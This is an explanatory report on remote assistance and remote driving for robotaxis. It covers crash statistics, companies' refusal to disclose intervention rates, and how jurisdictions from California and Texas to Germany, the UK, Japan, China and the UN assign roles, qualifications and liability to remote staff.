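The PARTS study of emergency braking is good evidence for one kind of machine veto, in cars with human drivers. There is no comparable public evidence that a robotaxi will reject dangerous advice. Six companies told Senator Markey that their cars would, but none said how many dangerous suggestions it had tested or what share its cars rejected. Waymo's filmed example of a car waiting for a cyclist shows that a veto can work, but not how often vetoes work.

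Most of what the public knows about human intervention comes from failures, such as the wrong answer in Austin and Tesla's crashes under remote control, so remote staff look worse than they are. Motional told Markey that remote assistance had never caused or contributed to a crash or near-miss. That is a better record than Waymo's or Tesla's, but Motional did not give the number of sessions. A record with no incidents would be impressive over 100,000 sessions but would prove very little over 100.

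On current evidence, a reviewer can put a fair amount of trust in a veto that stops a car from hitting something its sensors have clearly detected. The reviewer has much less reason to trust either the machine or the person to judge the state of a traffic light or a school bus's stop arm, so the next tests should focus on those judgments.

### Why crash rates do not settle the question

Waymo publishes the most detailed crash statistics of any robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, regardless of who was at fault.

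| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

These are very good results, and the method is careful. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure to allow for crashes not reported to the police. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers across four markets. In one of them, Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Analysts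 also caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

The statistics are evidence about the whole arrangement of planner, checker, remote staff and operating rules, but they can't show how much any one part contributed. A weak checker could go unnoticed if the planner is very good, because the checker would seldom have anything to reject, and careless agents could go unnoticed if the checker is good.

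There were also too few serious crashes to break down by cause. Waymo's cars had 55 fewer than the human rate predicts, a reduction of about 95%, which implies roughly 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. If a remote agent's mistake had caused one of the three, the published rate would not show it.

Bad answers can't have caused more serious crashes than the fleet had in total, but this limit is high compared with the model. If one unsafe act in 100 seriously injured someone, one unsafe act per million miles would produce 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, which is Waymo's entire published rate. The crash record therefore could not reliably distinguish a fleet whose agents never err from one whose agents commit four unsafe acts a week, each with a less than 1 in 100 chance of seriously injuring someone.

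The comparison leaves out some failures of remote assistance. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, to match police data on human drivers. The red-light incident of January 2024, in which a moped rider fell, would not have counted if the two vehicles never touched, as seems to be the case. The school bus incident in Austin is not included because there was no crash.

The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so it can't be used to assess the hardest decisions about stopping in a live lane. A car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes may contribute to a death without appearing in any crash database.

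The operator could separate the effects by keeping better records. For every crash, it could note whether a request for help was open in the preceding 30 seconds, whether the car had acted on an answer, and whether the checker had rejected a command. It could then compare the crash rate just after a remote answer with the rate in similar situations that the car handled without help. The comparison would be imperfect, because cars request help in harder situations, but it would be far more informative than an average over 271 million miles. Engineers could also simulate each vetoed command to see whether executing it would have caused a collision.

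### Why companies withhold intervention rates

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars use remote assistance and how often the human's input changes the driving plan. His office reports that all seven refused to say. It argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and it is most concerned about Tesla, whose staff can drive the cars remotely.

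The companies gave several reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles request remote help. May Mobility wrote that its rate constantly changes and that, without a standard definition, the companies' numbers would not be comparable and could mislead people. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material" to how well its system performs, since the car resolves most of them before anyone answers. It also said that the data would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and expansion plans. Tesla also cited trade secrets. Nuro warned that the details Markey requested could create security vulnerabilities, compromise privacy or disclose confidential information. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies and that it was confident in its approach.

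May Mobility and Waymo have reason to object to raw counts of requests for help. A cautious car that requests help with every unusual cone will look worse than one that drives past without detecting anything unusual. A low rate can result from good software or from software that fails to detect its own uncertainty. A company under pressure to report a low number might also make its cars request help less often, which would weaken the safety case's claim about requests.

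The companies' objections are an argument for reporting better numbers. Waymo's objection concerns requests that its cars resolve alone, but Markey also asked for the share of sessions that altered the driving plan, which excludes those requests. A common definition written by a regulator would resolve May Mobility's objection. The commercial worry is more reasonable, because a competitor could learn something from a detailed breakdown by city and type of request. But it could learn very little from the share of audited answers about school buses that were wrong. Companies could also give the sensitive figures to a regulator in confidence, as they do with much else.

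California's experience shows how hard it is to choose a good safety measure. For years, companies testing self-driving cars there had to file disengagement reports, which counted each time the autonomous mode was switched off, including when a test driver took over as a precaution. The California DMV dropped the reports in its 2026 rules because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". A company looked worse if its test drivers took over early and better if it tested on easy roads.

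Under the new rules, a company must file monthly reports of each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure that affects the driving task. It must give a cause, such as software, weather or loss of communication, and must report the failure even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. This count is more useful, but it depends heavily on what the company considers a failure. The California DMV defines one as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis". If a test driver brakes because the car is about to pass a school bus, and every component is working as designed, the company could argue that one bad decision does not meet the definition.

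For cars without anyone on board, the main replacement is the report on vehicles that get stuck in a traffic lane. The definition includes cars that need a remote driver, so the data would include a stranded car that a remote operator steers out of the lane. It would not include cases where an assistant answers a question, rightly or wrongly, and the car then continues by itself. Companies that apply for deployment must also submit data on certain braking events, which could include some vetoes but would not identify them as vetoes.

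California therefore has no regular count of remote answers, even though most driverless companies there rely on them. The department could collect four monthly figures from each company: how many safety-relevant answers its cars acted on or rejected, how many of those answers the company audited, how many of the audited answers were wrong, and how many of the wrong ones the cars rejected. These figures and the mileage that companies already report would be enough to replace every invented number in the error model with real data.

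## Meeting the legal requirements

A fleet operator also has to know whether the law lets a particular person advise, stop or steer its cars remotely. Legislators do not always distinguish assistance from driving in the same way engineers do. Jurisdictions also differ on who counts as the driver, who must be able to intervene, what qualifications that person needs and who is liable for a mistake. For example, if a remote worker wrongly tells a waiting robotaxi that a red light is green, the legal operator may be the software in one jurisdiction and the person who switched it on in another.

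### Who counts as the driver

The UN road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 define a driver as any person who drives a vehicle, and presuppose that the driver is human. An amendment to the 1968 convention treats the driver requirement as met while an automated system drives in compliance with the rules, but does not make the system the driver. Countries and states have therefore written their own definitions. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary on the website NewlyPossible, compares them.

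In Texas the driving system is the operator whenever it is engaged, and Florida applies the same rule for the purposes of its traffic code. In California the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever caused the system to engage. Under Sweden's trial rules, the person who activates the system is the driver, even if they are outside the car, until someone deactivates it. Germany treats anyone who steers a car remotely as its driver, and the Netherlands does the same in authorised experiments.

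The Texan definition suits a car that drives itself better than one that a person steers remotely. Texas defines a "human driver" as a natural person *in* the vehicle, which excludes a Tesla operator at a desk. Tesla recorded its driving system as engaged in all five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. If a Texas court accepted such a record, the software would be the legal operator of a car that a person had steered into a fence. Texas generally sends the citation to the vehicle's owner or to the company authorised to run the service, so the company would probably pay either way. But a mistaken entry in a crash report could lead the court to examine the wrong party's driving.

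A 2025 law requires companies to get that authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before they carry passengers or goods without a human driver. It leaves the application requirements and enforcement details to the department's rules.

### What California requires of remote staff

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* regulates remote drivers (section 227.38) and remote assistants (section 227.40) separately. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies both sections to commercial services as well. The DMV adopted its new rules on April 28, 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026).

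| Subject | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Required | Not required |
| Driving licence | Right type for the vehicle, held for three years | Any valid licence |
| Driving record | No more than one violation point; not at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone; no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Training | Certification for each type of driving task | Certification for each type of request |
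| Fatigue | Company must assess the risk and explain how it will reduce it | No requirement |
| Stopping the car | Must be able to bring it to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there | Same |
| Police stops | Must obey officers and not move the car unless they direct it | Same |

The lighter screening of assistants makes some sense, because a person can be good at interpreting traffic cones without being a good driver. Applying the fatigue requirement only to remote drivers is harder to justify, because a tired assistant can misread a school bus's stop arm, and Aurora's assistants typically work 12-hour shifts. The difference is greater for heavy trucks, whose remote drivers must follow the legal limits on truck drivers' hours and take part in drug and alcohol testing. Section 227.40 imposes neither requirement on assistants.

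The controlled stop must be "in its current travel path", and the vehicle must then be able to stay there without performing any functions in autonomous mode. A command that makes the car look for a space at the kerb would not meet this requirement. The company must provide the power to command this stop but may set its own rules for using it.

How the company builds the stop command may also affect which permit its staff need. The DMV follows SAE International in treating anyone who performs part of the driving task in real time, including braking, as a remote driver. An assistant may alert the driving system that it needs to stop and give it new goals. Someone whose button sends a request to the software, which then brakes, fits the definition of an assistant, but someone whose button operates the brakes directly is arguably driving and would need a remote driver's permit. A company that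 wants to keep its staff in the assistant category should have the driving system carry out the stop. If that system has failed, a backup should stop the vehicle without depending on an assistant's brake command.

An assistant could break the police rule by answering a routine question during a traffic stop, if the answer sets the car moving without an officer's direction. The assistant's screen should show that police have stopped the car, and until an officer agrees, the software should ignore any answer that would set it moving. Under the state's emergency-contact law, the same staff must also be able to help emergency officials immobilise or move a car.

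Neither section specifies where remote staff must work or which country must have issued an assistant's licence. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines could therefore qualify under both if they are trained, certified and licensed. By contrast, Ontario's pilot scheme for automated trucks requires the person overseeing a driverless truck to be in the vehicle or elsewhere in the province. Florida also has location and licensing requirements for "remote human operators".

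California has stricter requirements for the connection. A company that applies to test cars without a driver must certify that it continuously monitors each car and its communication link, using a redundant network. It must also describe what the car can do if the link degrades or fails, and state who is responsible after the car reaches a minimal risk condition. These rules are close to Brettin and colleagues' proposal, though describing the fallback is weaker than proving that the car can stop safely everywhere a person may operate it remotely.

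### Remote supervision in Europe and Asia

German law requires a driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person and can deactivate the driving function and approve manoeuvres. The law defines the job by these powers, so the supervisor may work remotely or in the vehicle. Section 14 of the ordinance on autonomous driving sets the qualifications. The original 2022 version required a driving licence and either an engineering degree or a technician's qualification, but an act of May 12, 2026 amended the section, so older guides may be out of date.

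A German company that wants someone to steer its cars from a desk must follow a separate ordinance on remote driving, in force from December 1, 2025 to November 30, 2030. It sets requirements for the driver's licence and fitness, the workplace and the communication link. A supervisor can approve a path past a truck without becoming the driver, but becomes the driver by steering the car past it. The company therefore needs to record when an employee changes roles, and anyone who does both jobs must meet both sets of requirements.

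The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, also provides for a person who intervenes without driving. This "remote intervention operator" can ask for a stop, confirm certain manoeuvres and change the route while the system goes on driving. Croatia has copied the role into its road law, which says the operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the car proposes while it is stationary, and may order a safe low-speed manoeuvre after it has come to a minimal-risk stop. The Croatian law is close to an authority table because it specifies both the command and the state the car must be in.

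The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the main duties to companies. An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a separately licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. A remote assistant's wrong answer could fall under either duty, since the operator's employee made the mistake but the vehicle's software acted on it. If different companies hold the two roles, their contract should specify who keeps the records and who investigates. The full authorisation and licensing system is not yet in force. In the meantime, companies can apply for permits to run pilot passenger services, but a permit does not make its holder an authorised entity or a licensed operator.

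Japan also requires companies to have people who can reach the car. Since April 1, 2023, a company that runs vehicles without a driver has needed a "specified automated operation" permit from the local Public Safety Commission. It must appoint a chief supervisor, who works remotely or on board and has some of a driver's safety duties. If the supervisor works remotely, the company must also designate someone who can travel to a crash and deal with any danger on the road, because a remote supervisor cannot look under a car or push it out of a junction. California's narrower requirement for a local technician does not start until July 2028.

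China has several overlapping sets of rules. Its national vocabulary, from 2021, defines a remote driver as someone who drives in real time without sitting at the ordinary controls, even if that person is elsewhere in the vehicle. Under Beijing's regulation, in force since April 1, 2025, staff on the monitoring platform issue warnings, respond to emergencies and can take over the driving when the platform, the car or the traffic requires it. The same person may therefore switch between supervising and driving.

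China published a mandatory standard for the vehicles themselves, GB 44721-2026, on July 30, 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027 and to all types a year later. Under the standard, a car that cannot continue should aim for a safe stop at the roadside, and stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A company that operates in both China and California needs two kinds of stop, because the car in China should normally leave the lane on its own, while an assistant in California must be able to hold the car in the lane. Moving to the roadside could be dangerous after a collision with a person, but the standard also requires the manoeuvre to minimise safety risks, which should allow the car to stay still.

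### The two UN texts of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle standards approved a framework for automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes the rules as the first global regulations of their kind. The framework consists of two texts with similar requirements but different legal force.

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty under which countries approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. It is not yet in force, despite the June vote. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's members on July 30, and they have six months to object. The regulation should take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. A country is not bound by it if it objects or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date.

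Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, but the regulation has no direct legal force. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start putting some or all of the regulation into national law, or to give written notice that it cannot. A robotaxi company therefore can't use the regulation as a permit to drive anywhere.

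GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. They cover systems with a "fallback user", who must be ready to take over. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* notes that both also cover systems without one.

The UN texts require a fallback user to be inside the vehicle. Before the handover is complete, this person must be correctly seated, able to drive, in contact with the steering control and looking at the area relevant to driving. SAE International's definitions allow a remote person to act as the fallback for a Level 3 system. Under the UN texts, a company could not get an empty car approved by relying on a remote person to take over when its system fails.

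### When a person asks for control

The UN texts do not make it entirely clear whether a person can always override the system. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a change request from September 2026, the current wording could be misread to mean that the system must begin a handover whenever a user asks. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, propose clarifying that, in systems without a fallback user, a handover should begin only if the system determines that the person is available to drive.

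Related proposals would let the system reduce its control gradually as the person takes over, and increase it again if the vehicle starts to respond unsafely. If the person is not properly engaged when the transition time runs out, the system would stop the car, or could keep driving if the person had requested the handover. The car would also have to explain why it had ended the handover.

These proposals fit the evidence that people often drive badly just after they resume control, but they could be dangerous when the system has made the mistake. If the software misses a pedestrian and the person in the driver's seat swerves, it may classify the swerve as unsafe and resist it, because it has detected only an empty road and a sudden turn. A rule that lets the car refuse a non-urgent request for control should not let it weaken an emergency manoeuvre, and hard braking by the person should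 take effect at once. China's standard for Level 3 cars is firmer on this point, since the system may not prohibit the fallback user from intervening while the car is carrying out its safe stop.

The proposals are still under discussion, so a designer should not treat them as law. But they could change the override rows of an authority table, and altering steering and braking controls after approval would be expensive.

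### Remote support and officials' instructions

The UN texts are much less complete on remote staff. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* counts 19 references to remote functions in the UN regulation, which defines only one of these functions, "remote termination". Remote termination disables a driving feature until someone rescinds the command, so it resembles withdrawing a whole fleet more than helping a vehicle past a blocked lane. The regulation also mentions "remote intervention", but only the proposed guidance explains it.

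GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the UK proposed sorting remote support into four categories: termination, fleet management, assistance and driving. The UK's paper also raises the possibility of new requirements for what a system does when expected remote support does not arrive. During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's cars waited at junctions for late replies, which shows why this is worth regulating.

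The UN texts also require strategies for obeying "road-safety agents", but do not define the term. The term presumably includes police officers, but it may be unclear whether it includes paramedics or road workers. The 1968 convention helps here because it gives an authorised official's instructions precedence over signs, signals and traffic rules, and requires that road users be able to identify the official at a distance.

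Draft guidance from April 2026 gives examples of instructions a car may receive: to pull over, give way, move out of the way, avoid a road or stay stopped after a collision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, officials may give them through lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs. The driving system does not have to carry out every instruction itself. A manufacturer may rely on remote intervention or let the official drive, and a system with a fallback user may hand control to that person.

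This flexibility is realistic, since cars still misread officers' gestures. But a car could satisfy the guidance with a procedure that is too slow for an emergency. The slow handover at the Austin shooting used one of the permitted methods. A reviewer should ask how long each method takes, and check that a car without a steering wheel does not rely on an official driving it. The guidance explains the requirements and adds no obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a version that still needed restructuring before a UN working party met in September.

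### What American federal law covers

In the United States, the states decide who may drive, while NHTSA regulates vehicles and their defects. Neither role clearly covers remote staff. Federal safety standards define a driver as the occupant immediately behind the steering control, so a Zoox robotaxi, which has no steering control, has no driver. In 2016 NHTSA treated Google's software as the driver of a proposed car without human controls, but it limited that interpretation to Google's design.

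NHTSA has since dealt with such vehicles through exemptions, including the one that cleared Zoox to charge for rides in July 2026. These exemptions concern the vehicle's equipment and do not establish whether the people who support it are competent.

NHTSA is updating its guidance, which would remain voluntary. It opened a request for comments on July 31, 2026, and one of the possible chapters is "Remote Assistance and Operational Oversight". Others would cover emergency responders and what a car does after a crash. The comment period runs until July 31, 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and NHTSA may extend it. The agency plans to publish draft chapters one at a time, so some advice on remote staff could appear before the full document.

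Crash reporting gives NHTSA more leverage. The agency says it has asked to renew its reporting requirements for three years, with changes that reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. A remote person's part in a crash is safety-critical. Tesla's reports show that an investigator can miss it if the company leaves the relevant field blank, so NHTSA should use the revised form to ask every company whether anyone advised or drove the car remotely just before impact.

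NHTSA can also address remote operations through recalls. Waymo's remedy for cars entering freeway construction zones included more remote assistance, so a federal recall already depends partly on how well remote staff perform. The new inquiry into Waymo's school bus violations may test how far this power extends. If agents' wrong answers caused some of the remaining incidents, Waymo may need to change more than its software, and a standard that describes only the car is little help in judging whether those changes are adequate.

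### Who answers for a wrong intervention

The legal consequences may differ depending on whether a remote worker tells a car that a red light is green or steers it through the same light, even though the danger to a moped rider in the junction is identical.

In California, the first car remains in autonomous mode because its software is still driving. Police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes this as a new power to cite companies for moving violations. If the remote worker performs the whole driving task, the second car is in neither autonomous mode nor "conventional mode", which requires a driver in the driver's seat. The notice covers only violations in autonomous mode. But the state's definition of a driver includes a person who controls the car outside that mode and does not require that person to sit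 in it, so the remote worker may be personally responsible for the violation.

It would be odd if an employee had to answer for a mistake made while driving from inside the vehicle but not for the same mistake made while driving remotely. California could fix this by extending the notice to violations that occur during remote driving. The state could still take away a careless remote driver's permit as well.

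In Germany the second worker is the driver and has a driver's legal duties. The first, a technical supervisor, is not the driver but still has supervisory duties. An injured person can usually claim against the vehicle's keeper, in most cases the fleet company, without proving that anyone was careless. The distinction between the two workers therefore matters less to the victim, though it may matter a great deal to the workers. Croatia also makes the company responsible, with some exceptions, for traffic offences by a fully automated vehicle it owns.

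The UK separates compensation from punishment. If a listed vehicle causes a crash in Great Britain while driving itself, its insurer is directly liable to the injured person. The victim does not first have to establish whether a remote assistant or the software made the mistake, which addresses much of Koopman's concern about expensive product liability cases. This direct liability may not apply while a person is steering the vehicle remotely, since it is then not driving itself. Regulators will be able to impose civil sanctions on the authorised entity and suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Under the act, a senior manager can also be personally liable for an offence committed with their consent or connivance, so the person who approved a dangerous procedure can be liable as well as the company.

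An operator should therefore add the legal role to each row of its authority table, separately for every place where it runs cars. Its log should record when a worker starts and stops driving, and which version of the procedure was in force. Before remote staff start work, the operator should tell them whether sending a command legally makes them the driver, and whether it will pay for their legal defence.

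### Where the same remote action is required, allowed or forbidden

In the table, "required" means a company must provide the role or power, even if its staff seldom use it. The UN entries apply only in countries that have brought the texts into force. A dash means none of the rules described above clearly applies.

| Remote action | Required | Allowed | Forbidden or outside the role |
|---|---|---|---|
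| Supervise driverless trips | Germany; Japan, remotely or on board; Ontario's driverless trucks; UK, once licensing begins | Switzerland, as a defined role | — |
| Approve a manoeuvre | Germany: supervisor must have this power | California; EU; Switzerland | — |
| Order a stop | California: in the car's current path; Germany: supervisor can deactivate the driving function | EU: operator can request a minimal-risk manoeuvre | — |
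| Steer and brake from a desk | — | California, with a permit; Germany, until November 30, 2030; Netherlands, in authorised experiments; Beijing, when the situation requires it | EU and Croatia: outside the remote intervention operator's role |
| Serve as the fallback that the car depends on | — | — | UN texts; China's new standard; California, where driverless cars must be Level 4 or 5 |
| Oversee cars from another country | — | California: no location limit in the two sections on remote staff | Ontario: must be in the province |
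| Move a car during a police stop | California, if an officer directs it and staff have that power | UN draft guidance: remote intervention is one way to obey an official | California, without an officer's direction |
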